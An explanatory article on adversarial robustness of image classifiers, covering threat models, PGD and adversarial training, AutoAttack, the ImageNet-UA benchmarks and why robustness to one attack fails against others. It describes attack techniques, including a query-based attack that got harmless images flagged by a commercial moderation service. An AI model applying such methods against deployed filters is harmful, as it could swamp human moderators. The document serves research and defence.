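# Robustness to Tested Attacks and Failure Against Unforeseen Ones

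## What does it mean to say that a model is robust?

In machine learning, a model is robust if it keeps giving correct answers when its inputs change in ways that shouldn't matter. Engineers want this because cameras get dirty and microphones pick up traffic, and because some people will change an input on purpose to make the model fail. An input built to make a model fail is called an adversarial example, and adversarial robustness is the ability to handle such inputs correctly.

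Modern research on robustness dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change to a photograph too small for a person to notice could make a neural network put it in a different class. Even highly accurate networks can fail this way. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and it read 99.2% of the test digits correctly. After a single computed adjustment to each image, which changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, it read 6.4% correctly. The same vocabulary is now used for chatbots, whose developers report that a model withstands "jailbreaks", prompts that get past its safeguards. In both fields, "robust" is shorthand for the result of a measurement.

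### The threat model

A claim that a model is robust depends on assumptions about the attacker, called the threat model. Some of these assumptions concern what the attacker knows, which is everything about the model in a white-box setting and only how it answers queries in a black-box setting. The central assumption is which inputs the attacker may submit. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) represents this assumption as a function N, where N(x) is the set of variants the attacker may substitute for an input x, including x itself. For images, N(x) is usually called the perturbation set.

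Adversarial risk is then a definite quantity. Take an input x with correct answer y, and a loss ℓ, a number that grows as the answer of the model f gets worse. Find the variant in N(x) with the largest loss. Do the same for every input, and average:

R(f, N) = average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, R is the share of inputs x for which at least one variant in N(x) makes the model answer wrongly, and 1 − R is the robust accuracy. Enlarging N cannot lower the risk, because the maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets right, because N(x) includes x itself.

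The formula averages the worst-case loss over ordinary data. The attacker picks the worst variant of each input but does not choose the inputs themselves. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this average, called adversarial risk, from the worst-case risk of the whole system, which is the largest loss on any input it could receive. Adversarial risk is only a lower bound on that worst-case risk. A model with 99% robust accuracy still fails on one input in a hundred, and an attacker who can choose the starting input can choose one of those.

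Most research on images has used one family of sets, the Lp balls. An image can be treated as a list of numbers, and an Lp norm measures the difference between two images. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, the L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The Lp ball around x contains every image whose distance from x is at most some limit ε. The best-studied case uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes such as frog, truck and horse, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255. Brightness runs from 0 to 255, so no value may change by more than 8. Even with this limit, a typical ball contains 17^3072 images, a number about 3,780 digits long, because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 17 permitted settings.

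Researchers keep the limit ε low so that the true label stays the same throughout the ball. Uesato and colleagues explain that researchers can then score the model on any point in the ball without asking a person what the altered picture shows. Mądry and colleagues point out that once each pixel may move by more than half its range, an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, from which no classifier can recover the original label.

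### Searching the ball, and training against the search

There are too many images to check one at a time, so researchers use a search method instead. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It uses the gradient, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly.

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The loss is usually cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
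3. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in whichever direction raises the loss.
4. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then perhaps restart from another random point, and keep the worst image found.

Each step computes x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(g) ), where g is the gradient and Π the projection. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with 7 steps of size α = 2 and a limit of ε = 8, so a pixel value of 100 must stay between 92 and 108. If the random start puts it at 97 and the gradient is positive at every step, the value rises through 99, 101, 103, 105 and 107 to 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, where it stays. The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes a single step of size ε.

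This climb may not end at the worst image in the ball, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues tested how much that matters by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better.

Adversarial training puts the search inside the training loop. Ordinary training picks the model's parameters θ so that the average loss is small. Adversarial training picks them so that the average of the maximised loss is small:

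min over θ of [ average over (x, y) of max over x′ in N(x) of ℓ(f(x′), y) ]

At each step the trainer runs PGD against the current model, then updates the model on the attacked images with their original labels. Danskin's theorem shows that this update reduces the outer quantity under certain smoothness conditions. Neural networks do not strictly meet those conditions, and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but the loss still fell steadily in the experiments. A training step with ten search steps takes about nine times as much computation, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). Cutting the search short can ruin the result. With a large ε, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on the one-step attack learned to handle its images but had no resistance to PGD.

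Their own CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% clean accuracy and 45.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step search. Progress since then has been slow. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 models that the public leaderboard RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy, and the most robust model reaches 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. On average, their clean accuracy is about 7.6 points lower than that of ordinarily trained models with the same or a similar architecture.

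### What a search can establish

An attack that finds a misclassified variant of an image proves that the model is not robust on that image, but an attack that finds none doesn't prove that the model is robust, because the search may have missed one. Robust accuracy measured with an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in the paper that introduced the *RobustBench* leaderboard, note that computing the exact value for an Lp ball is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, which makes it infeasible at scale.

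How loose the bound is depends on how hard the tester searches for attacked images. For the same MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy against the one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of PGD, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 restarts. Other defences fared far worse under stronger attacks. Uesato and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, a defence that cleans up an image before classifying it, from 75% to under 10%. They also reduced the accuracy of an ImageNet defence that strips noise from the image from 75% to 0%. Their main tool was a search that changes the image slightly in random directions and measures how the output changes. Because it needs no gradients, it still works on defences that hide or scramble the gradient, where PGD fails. Testing can also be weak because the tester builds attacked images against a different model, often the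 undefended original, and only tries them out on the defended one. Uesato and colleagues describe a model that loses almost no accuracy to such transferred images although its true accuracy under attack is 0%.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, then checked the field more systematically. Their AutoAttack runs four searches in sequence: two self-tuning versions of PGD, one search for the smallest change that causes an error, and one random search that doesn't use gradients. An image counts as a failure if any of the four succeeds. On 49 published models, the measured robust accuracy was below the published figure in all but one case, and more than 10 points below in 13 cases. One defence had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. Within the same perturbation ball, the PGD version that maximises cross-entropy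 measured 89.48%, and the version with a different loss measured 0%. Cross-entropy can mislead because when a network puts nearly all its probability on the correct class, the gradient rounds to zero and the search has no direction to follow. Adversarial training held up much better. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues dropped from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. AutoAttack is still the leaderboard's standard search.

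Average-case testing does not have this problem. RobustBench also ranks models on common corruptions, such as noise and blur, which mimic unintentional changes to images. It averages accuracy over the types and severities of corruption. Because this test does not search for the worst case, a bigger sample gives a better estimate. Uesato and colleagues explain that the loss on held-out test data is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, meaning it is correct on average, while an adversarial risk estimated by a search tends to be too low. Running more images through the same weak attack makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

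The opposite approach is to prove that no variant in N(x) changes the answer, which gives a lower bound on robust accuracy. Together, an attack search and a proof can narrow the range in which the true value lies. For one MNIST model in Croce and Hein's survey, trained with certification in mind, the search shows that robust accuracy is at most 93.96% and the proof shows that it is at least 93.32%, which leaves 64 of the 10,000 test digits undecided. Such close agreement is uncommon. On CIFAR-10 with large perturbations, Croce and Hein judged the provable methods of the time not yet competitive with adversarial training, and Croce and colleagues warn that proved bounds are often well below the true robust accuracy when certification was not part of training. A proof also applies only to the variants in N(x), so a certificate for the L-infinity ball does not cover an image rotated by ten degrees.

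### Three choices behind one percentage

A robust accuracy measured by a search depends on which inputs the attacker may use, how the search goes through them, and how failures are judged. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) similarly separates the set of inputs from the search. Ideally, the set would contain every image that a person would still see as the same picture, but that set is too vaguely defined to compute over. The search maximises a stand-in loss instead of the error itself, so the model may still classify the image with the highest loss correctly.

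The judge gets less attention because its task looks trivial for small pixel changes, where it compares the model's answer with the original image's label. In what they call a small-scale study, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the images that fooled their best model. They estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their original label, and that human accuracy also levels off near 90%. If that holds up, 75% robust accuracy should be compared with a ceiling of about 90%. A weak search makes a model look more robust than it is, while a label that no longer fits makes it look less robust.

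Robust accuracy also depends on which altered inputs the attacker may use. Suppose a classifier labels 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. A pixel attack within a small L-infinity ball makes it misclassify 300 of those 800, and an attack that rotates the image slightly makes it misclassify a different 200. Robust accuracy is 50% against the pixel attack and 60% against rotation. It is only 30% against an attacker who can choose either attack for each image, because the classifier labels only 300 images correctly under both.

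Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, define both ways of combining such results. In the example, averaging the error over the attack types gives a robust accuracy of 55%, while taking the error over the union of the sets gives 30%. They regard the union as the natural measure for security, since an attacker has no reason to divide their effort evenly among the attacks. The union figure cannot be calculated from the separate figures because it also depends on how many images both attacks break. If the 200 rotated images had been among the 300 that the pixel attack broke, the union figure would have been 50%.

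Suppose a stronger pixel search breaks 340 images instead of 300. The 50% becomes 46%, which is a better estimate of the same quantity. Adding rotation to the attack would measure a different quantity and would not change how accurate the 50% is. More searching inside the ball would not have found the rotated images, because they lie outside it. Dai and colleagues therefore distinguish the source threat model, which the defender trains on, from the target threat model, which the attacker uses.

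### What a real attacker may do

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) approached the choice of set from a security perspective, asking what attackers of deployed systems are free to submit. They describe five action spaces.

| Action space | What the attacker may submit | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given example with changes that no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
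| Content-preserving perturbation | A given example with any changes that keep its content | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter; viewers put up with odd cropping |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would look real to a person | People on a face-recognition blacklist walk in disguised, past guards who watch for odd behaviour |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a required payload | A spam email still has to deliver its advertisement, and malware still has to run |
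| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the two perturbation rows, the attacker starts from a given example. In the other three, the attacker builds the input from scratch, and the definition of adversarial risk fits less well, because N(x) no longer depends on x and the label of x doesn't help score the attacker's input. Judging an input took almost no work when the set was a small ball, but it gets harder as the set widens. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether the attacker or the defender moves first, since a defender who has already seen the attack can train on it.

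They complained that well over fifty papers at the time cited security as a motive but all used the same action space. It was the only one for which they could find no real case. A popular example was a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can cover it with a bag or knock it down. The Lp ball is also not a good model of what people fail to notice, because shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most pictures it is a large change in every Lp norm.

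They also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. In the invented example above, 200 of the 1,000 images would work. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, so it tends to make a model more vulnerable to this attack.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with that last point in the text. He argues that attackers care whether an error is easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, which the number of errors on ordinary data does not capture. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In the comparison the paper reproduces, one adversarially trained model is preferable to an undefended one only if attackers who keep to the assumed threat model are present at least 7.1% of the time. This is a sensible way to set the trade-off, but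 it assumes that the threat model is the right one.

The Lp ball can fairly be defended as a starting point. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient, and a model that fails under invisible noise is unlikely to cope with anything harsher. Goodfellow and two co-authors had proposed the problem as a toy that was easy to score, hoping that whatever solved it would solve other problems too. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues thought that hope had failed, because the best solutions optimised the metric directly and did not seem to carry over to other threat models.

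## Does an image classifier trained against one attack withstand others?

Training a classifier against one attack usually gives it some protection against others, though much less than against the attack used in training. Strengthening this training past a certain point can reduce protection against the other attacks. Researchers first saw the problem on MNIST, with the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained against changes of at most 0.3 per pixel.

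### The MNIST network outside its ball

By the middle of 2018 nobody had broken that classifier within its limit, although many researchers had tried. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, used an L1 limit instead, which lets an attacker change a few pixels by far more than 0.3 if most of the others are left alone. Gilmer and colleagues describe the result as a failure to withstand even small changes under norms other than L-infinity.

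Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, also examined this defence and concluded that MNIST was far from solved. They wanted a model that could be fooled only by large changes that make sense to a person, such as turning a 4 almost into a 9. Their model learns what each digit looks like and compares new images with that. They attacked it under three norms, including L0, which counts how many pixels change. They report that most images that fooled it were close to the point where a person would also hesitate between the two digits.

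Gilmer and colleagues dropped the requirement that changes be small, because someone trying to get embarrassing pictures of a person past an automatic filter can alter them freely as long as the victim stays recognisable. To imitate this on MNIST, they defined the foreground as every pixel brighter than 0.7 plus all pixels within two steps of a pixel that bright, and let the attacker change the background pixels at will. Accuracy fell to 0%. They also tried drawing a line across the digit at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model. The median number of tries before the model made an error was six.

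This did not surprise them, since Mądry and colleagues had never claimed protection against such changes. A defender who expected lines could also train on them, but raising the limit above 0.3 would not help. The background changes are so large that an Lp ball big enough to contain them would also contain images of other digits, and a model robust over all of it would have to give a 3 and an 8 the same answer.

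### Five types of attack on photographs

MNIST is small and artificial, and these tests each compared only a few attacks. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, ran a more systematic comparison on full-size photographs. They used 100 of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, and ResNet-50, a widely used network with 50 layers. Besides L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, they included two that the Lp norms describe poorly:

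- The JPEG attack works on the compressed form of the image. The JPEG format stores each small block of a picture as a mixture of wave patterns, and the attack limits how far the amount of each pattern may change.
- The elastic attack warps the image. It moves each pixel a short way along a smooth field of arrows, as if someone had printed the picture on rubber and stretched it.

Kang and colleagues used five types of attack at six or seven sizes each, for a total of 32 attacks. They trained models against each type at a range of sizes and tested every model against all 32 attacks.

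Attack sizes can't be compared directly across types, because a limit of 8 on pixel changes and a limit of 8 on warping measure different things. Pairing a strong L2 attack with a weak elastic one will make L2 training appear to protect against warping. Kang and colleagues therefore chose a range of sizes for each type. At the smallest size, a model trained against the attack should be about as accurate under it as an ordinary model is on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce the trained model's accuracy or confuse people. When the researchers deliberately chose badly matched ranges, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were.

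Training against large elastic distortions raised accuracy against large elastic distortions and lowered it against all the other attack types. This held across the whole range of sizes, so an unlucky choice of size cannot explain it. L2 training did better, since over most of the range L2-trained models were slightly weaker than L-infinity-trained models against L-infinity attacks and stronger against everything else. Kang and colleagues were not sure that their search for the worst elastic distortion had fully succeeded, so the reported accuracies against elastic attacks may be somewhat too high.

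### ImageNet-UA in 2019: a score relative to specialists

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019), by much the same group, turned this comparison into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. It defines an unforeseen attack as one that the defence's designer did not know about and that does not change the label a person would give the image. The benchmark adds three attacks to the five above. Fog and Snow imitate weather, and Gabor covers the image with striped noise. Each attack adjusts the details of its pattern to cause errors. The optimised snowflakes were fainter than random snow but fooled the models more often.

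Defenders may train on L-infinity or L2 attacks, while L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor are only for testing. Kang and colleagues trained 48 models on the same 100 classes, each model against one of these eight attacks.

Their score compares a model with specialists. For an attack A at size ε, the adversarial training accuracy, ATA(A, ε), is the best accuracy that they could reach against A by training on A itself. The score of a model M against A, called UAR, adds up accuracy over six sizes and divides by the specialists' total:

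UAR(A) = 100 × [ sum over k = 1…6 of Acc(A, ε_k, M) ] / [ sum over k = 1…6 of ATA(A, ε_k) ]

A score of 100 therefore means "as good as training on this very attack", which can be far from 100% accuracy. For L-infinity, the specialists reached 84.6%, 82.1%, 76.2%, 66.9%, 40.1% and 12.9% at the six sizes, an average of about 60%, so a score of 89.1 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 54%. Using six sizes also reduces the risk of misjudging a model from a single size. One L2-trained model seemed to resist elastic distortions well when they were small, but it did not resist larger ones well.

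Kang and colleagues raised the limit on pixel changes in L-infinity training and measured the effect on mUAR, their main measure, which is the unweighted average of the six UAR scores for the test-only attacks.

| Training limit (of 255) | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Score against L-infinity | Score against L2 | Mean score on the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
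| 1 | 86.2 | 46.4 | 54.2 | 30.7 |
| 2 | 85.5 | 59.8 | 64.4 | 36.9 |
| 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |

Up to a limit of 4, all three robustness scores rise together, and accuracy on unaltered images falls by less than 3 points. Above 4, the L-infinity score climbs another 17 points while the mean score on unforeseen attacks drops. A developer who tested only with L-infinity attacks would choose the model trained at 16, but the model trained at 4 scores almost 5 points higher against the unforeseen attacks and is over 9 points more accurate on unaltered images.

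Some of the decline reflects lost accuracy on unaltered images. That accuracy falls by about a sixth as the limit rises from 4 to 32, and a proportional fall in the mean score would have left it near 36 instead of 31.8. Kang and colleagues attribute the decline to models fitting L-infinity changes too closely. Their summary, that current defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks, is a little harsher than their numbers justify, because even the most over-trained model in the table scores more than twice as high as the undefended one.

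L2 training with a limit of 2400 raised the mean to 50.7. On an image of this size, that limit allows every value to change by about 6 out of 255, or fewer values to change by much more. The model improved on every attack except Fog, even warping and snow, which look nothing like L2 noise. Training against both L-infinity and L2 took twice the computation and raised the mean to 50.9. The specialist models all scored above 80 against the attacks they were trained on, and many scored above 90.

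Some models improved without training on attacked images. AugMix, a method that trains on random blends of simple image edits, raised the mean score of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. Training a larger network on about a billion images raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

### The later edition: bounded distortions of many kinds

Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later rebuilt the benchmark under the same title. The paper first appeared in 2019, but this version cites work from 2023. It uses all of ImageNet, includes nineteen attacks outside the Lp family, eighteen of them new, and replaces the specialist-relative score with plain accuracy, so its scores are not comparable with the ones above.

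All nineteen attacks share one recipe.

1. Write a function A that takes an image x and a list of numbers δ and returns a distorted image, A(x, δ). The numbers in δ, called latent variables, control the distortion. They might be the brightness of each snowflake.
2. Put a limit on δ, so that its L-infinity or L2 norm is at most ε. The perturbation set is then every image A(x, δ) that stays within this limit.
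3. Run projected gradient descent on δ instead of on the pixels. The gradient passes back through the classifier and through A.

The Wood attack overlays an image with concentric rings that resemble wood grain, and a gradient search adjusts the inputs to the wave function that draws them. In one comparison, trying 1,000 random settings per image left the classifier's accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient search cut it to 7.2%.

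The benchmark has eight core attacks and eleven others for tuning defences and for fuller evaluations. Defenders may not train on the core attacks and must let the tester compute gradients through their model. The table gives the accuracy of four models under each core attack, in percent. The two ResNet-50 models were adversarially trained, while ConvNeXt-V2-large and DINOv2 were not.

| Core attack | What the attacker controls | ResNet-50, L-infinity training | ResNet-50, L2 training | ConvNeXt-V2-large | DINOv2 (large) |
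|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Values in the compressed image | 6.9 | 39.7 | 0.0 | 14.3 |
| Elastic | Direction and amount of warping | 11.8 | 11.9 | 39.1 | 42.6 |
| Wood | Rings laid over the image | 23.9 | 19.4 | 34.4 | 39.7 |
| Glitch | Shifts of colour within horizontal bars of a greyed image | 14.4 | 12.2 | 21.4 | 17.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | Fill colour and border shade of overlaid polygons | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
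| Pixel | How coarse each block of the image becomes | 5.2 | 9.7 | 15.5 | 17.2 |
| Snow | Brightness of each snowflake | 15.6 | 15.4 | 4.0 | 14.2 |
| Gabor | Placement and strength of striped noise | 1.2 | 2.5 | 23.1 | 29.9 |
| Mean of the eight (UA2) | | 10.0 | 13.9 | 19.2 | 27.7 |

The last row is the headline figure, Unforeseen Adversarial Accuracy:

UA2 = (1/|𝐀|) × sum over A in 𝐀 of Acc(A, ε_A, f)

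𝐀 is the set of eight attacks, f is the model, and ε_A is the limit for attack A. Kaufmann and colleagues report the middle of three distortion levels by default.

An undefended ResNet-50 classifies 76.1% of unaltered images correctly and scores 1.6% on UA2. L-infinity training with a limit of 8/255 raises UA2 to 10.0% but lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 54.5%. L2 training reaches 13.9% on UA2 and 56.1% on unaltered images, so Kaufmann and colleagues recommend it as the stronger baseline. The columns above weaken that case, because L2 training's whole lead comes from the JPEG attack, where it scores 39.7% and L-infinity training scores 6.9%. Averaged over the other seven attacks, the L-infinity model scores 10.4% and the L2 model 10.2%.

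Their results on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark are also mixed. L2 training leads in one comparison, 45.8% to 41.5%, and trails in another with a different L2 limit, 21.4% to 39.8%. The two methods are level when trained with about fifty million generated images. L2 training may still be the better choice on photographs, where the 2019 studies found a broader advantage, but the size of that advantage depends on which attacks are averaged.

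ConvNeXt-V2-large is a newer network that was first trained on unlabelled images. An L-infinity attack with a limit of 4/255 reduces its accuracy to 0.0%, but the network scores 19.2% on UA2, almost twice the score of the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50. A model with no L-infinity robustness can therefore resist other attacks better than a model trained against L-infinity attacks.

L-infinity training can still help newer networks. An older ConvNeXt scores 9.7% with ordinary training, while one of the same size scores 22.3% after L-infinity training. Training methods designed for unseen attacks score higher than plain Lp training, for example 29.5% versus 25.0% on a 100-class version.

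DINOv2, which learned from a very large collection of unlabelled images, has the highest score, but the paper gives two sets of figures for it. One is an L-infinity accuracy of 27.7% and a UA2 of 27.2%, and the other is 15.3% and 27.7%. The second set must be right, or nearly so, because the eight accuracies in the table above average 27.7% and a separate L-infinity test also gives 15.3%.

DINOv2's 15.3% accuracy against the L-infinity attack fell to 0.0% when Kaufmann and colleagues replaced plain projected gradient descent with the stronger searches from AutoAttack. Its accuracy was 0.0% at every limit they tried. The same change lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 only from 38.9% to 33.8% at 4/255. The plain search's results for DINOv2 were already suspicious because accuracy fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the limit grew from 2/255 to 8/255, and real robustness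 should shrink faster than that. All eight core attacks use the same plain search, so DINOv2's UA2 score may also be too high, though nobody can tell by how much without running stronger versions of those attacks.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tested models against random, unoptimised versions of the same distortions, which resemble ordinary bad weather and bad cameras more than an attack. Adversarial training had improved accuracy on the optimised distortions, but on the random ones the ranking reversed, with the undefended ResNet-50 at 55.2%, the L2-trained model at 43.2% and the L-infinity-trained model at 40.6%.

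### An average over eight fenced areas

UA2 models an unusual attacker, who is assigned one of eight attack types at random and then looks for the worst distortion of that type. If the attacker can also choose the type, the union case of Tramèr and Boneh, a model's accuracy cannot exceed its lowest accuracy on any single type. That limit is 0.7% for the L-infinity-trained ResNet-50, 0.3% for the L2-trained one, 0.0% for ConvNeXt-V2-large and 14.2% for DINOv2. The true figures are probably lower. L2 training raises average accuracy from 1.6% to 13.9% but barely changes the worst case.

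The 2019 mean score has the same weakness. Averages help researchers compare training methods because they show progress that a minimum near zero would hide, but they are a poor guide to how a deployed classifier would do against someone who tries several attacks.

Each unforeseen attack also has its own limit, ε, on how much it can change an image, which keeps the pictures recognisable. Paid raters labelled 95.4% of unaltered images and 91.2% of attacked ones correctly, so models have a lot of room to improve. The exception was Glitch, where raters labelled 80.2% of images correctly and marked 16.0% as corrupted or ambiguous, so the images themselves may explain part of the failure on that attack.

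Kaufmann and colleagues chose attacks that are convenient to search. They wanted attacks that are fast, have usable gradients, work on any image collection and have an exact limit, so they left out attacks that use image generators, which are hard to bound, and rotations, which need a slow brute-force search. A real attacker need not prefer distortions with gradients. Kang and colleagues said in 2019 that their benchmark gives no guarantee over all conceivable attacks. A low score proves that a defence fails to generalise, but a high score would show only that it generalises to eight particular distortions at moderate strength. None of the eight places a physical object in the scene, such as the printed eyeglass frames that other researchers have used to fool face recognition.

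### Starting from an image that belongs to no class

The attacks described so far all start from a picture the classifier was built to recognise. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) kept the usual L-infinity ball but centred it on out-of-distribution images, which come from a different source than the training data. These included holiday photographs shown to a digit classifier, and pure random noise. They then ran projected gradient descent towards a randomly chosen class.

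Such images have no correct label, so robust accuracy doesn't apply to them. Sehwag and colleagues instead report the attack's success rate, which is how often the classifier gives the class the attacker chose, so a higher number is worse for the defender. The table gives this rate, in percent, for three defended models. The certified model's training yields a proof of robustness around the MNIST test digits.

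| Starting images | CIFAR-10 model, adversarial training (limit 8/255) | MNIST model, adversarial training (limit 0.3) | MNIST model, certified (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 22.9 | 97.6 | 67.2 |
| MNIST | 5.1 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| ImageNet | 44.9 | 97.2 | 72.1 |
| VOC12 (photographs of objects) | 54.9 | 99.3 | 68.7 |
| Photographs from the internet | 46.3 | 95.4 | 58.4 |
| Random noise | 87.9 | 100 | 79.0 |

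Adversarial training cuts the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10 test images from 100% to 22.9%. When the attacker starts from noise instead, the rate rises to 87.9% against the same classifier, with the same norm and limit on the perturbation. Attacks on the MNIST model almost never succeed when they start from a digit, but succeed at least 95% of the time when they start from anything else. The certified model is hardly more robust to these other starting points, although its proof still holds for the small balls around digits.

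A classifier with ten classes and no "none of these" option must assign even noise to a class, such as aeroplane. The CIFAR-10 model does this for unaltered noise with an average confidence of 0.52. The attack lets the attacker choose the class and raises the confidence to 0.86. This matters for systems that reject unfamiliar images by looking for low confidence. One such detector, ODIN, caught more than 78% of unaltered out-of-distribution images, but after the attack it missed 81.6% of the internet photographs at a limit of 8/255.

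When the attacker had to reach the class the model rated least likely, success rates against the CIFAR-10 model fell to 7.1% for attacks starting from noise and 12.2% for those starting from internet photographs, compared with 5.1% for those starting from test images. Attacks starting from digits succeeded less often than those starting from CIFAR-10 images. Sehwag and colleagues also found that adding a few attacked outside images to training, under a separate "background" class, improved resistance, even for some image sources left out of training.

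They tried the method on Clarifai's commercial content-moderation service without access to its model. They took 30 harmless images of digits, clothing and noise, all of which the service rated safe. With an average of about 3,000 queries per attack, they got every image rated as each of the four other categories, "suggestive", "explicit", "gore" and "drugs", with a mean confidence of 0.7. Thirty images is a small sample, and a service could notice thousands of queries from one user. But an attacker with many fake accounts could use such images to flood human moderators with harmless pictures to review, and the pictures wouldn't need to show anything in particular.

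## Why does robustness to one attack fail to carry over to another?

Better training might close some of the gaps that Kang, Kaufmann and their colleagues measured, but others might be unavoidable, because the features that protect a classifier against one attack can expose it to another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that such conflicts exist for a simple kind of artificial data, on which no classifier can withstand two particular attacks at once. Later work bounded how much protection a classifier can lose when the attacker departs from the attack used in training, and showed why training against a much larger set of changes to the input doesn't solve the problem.

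### Two attacks that no classifier can withstand together

Tramèr and Boneh study a task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each example is a list of numbers, called features. One feature is strong and the other d features are weak:

- The strong feature x₀ equals the label y with probability p₀ and equals −y otherwise.
- Each weak feature x₁, …, x_d is a random draw from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d, and α is a constant.

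With d = 10,000, α = 2 and p₀ = 0.95, η is 0.02. A weak feature therefore averages 0.02 for one class and −0.02 for the other, with random scatter fifty times as large. One weak feature is almost useless alone, but the sum of all 10,000 averages 200 for class +1 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class about 97.7% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker may change every feature by up to 2η = 0.04, while an L1 attacker may change the features by up to 2 in total.

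A classifier that uses only the strong feature, x₀, is robust to the L-infinity attacker, who can lower x₀ only from 1 to 0.96. The L1 attacker can use the whole budget to move x₀ from 1 to −1, which always fools the classifier. A classifier that sums the weak features is robust to the L1 attacker, who can lower an average sum of 200 only to 198, but not to the L-infinity attacker, who can lower it by 10,000 × 0.04 = 400, to −200.

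| Classifier | Error on unaltered examples | Error under L-infinity changes of 0.04 | Error under L1 changes of 2 | Average over the two attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the strong feature | 5% | 5% | 100% | 52.5% |
| Sign of the sum of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 50.1% |

Tramèr and Boneh call two perturbation types mutually exclusive when, on a two-class task, every classifier's error averaged over the two types is at least one half. Their Theorem 1 states that no classifier, however much data and computation went into it, can do better than the 50% average of one that always answers +1.

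The proof compares two altered examples. The first starts in class +1 and has every weak feature lowered by 0.04. Its weak features then follow the distribution for class −1, while its strong feature still follows the distribution for class +1. The second starts in class −1 and has the sign of its strong feature reversed, an L1 change of 2. Its features then follow the same distributions as those of the first, so no classifier can tell the two apart. Their correct answers differ, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The same argument works with the classes swapped, so the classifier's accuracies under these two changes add up to exactly 100%. An attacker who searches for worse changes within the same limits can only lower this total.

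Each attack stays within its own limit but far exceeds the other's. The L-infinity attack changes the features by a total of 400, which is 200 times the L1 limit, and the L1 attack changes one feature by 2, which is 50 times the L-infinity limit. A model therefore has to rely on a feature that only a large change can alter to resist L-infinity attacks, but on evidence spread over many features to resist L1 attacks. The argument extends to other pairs of norms Lp and Lq with 1/p + 1/q = 1 and p < 2.

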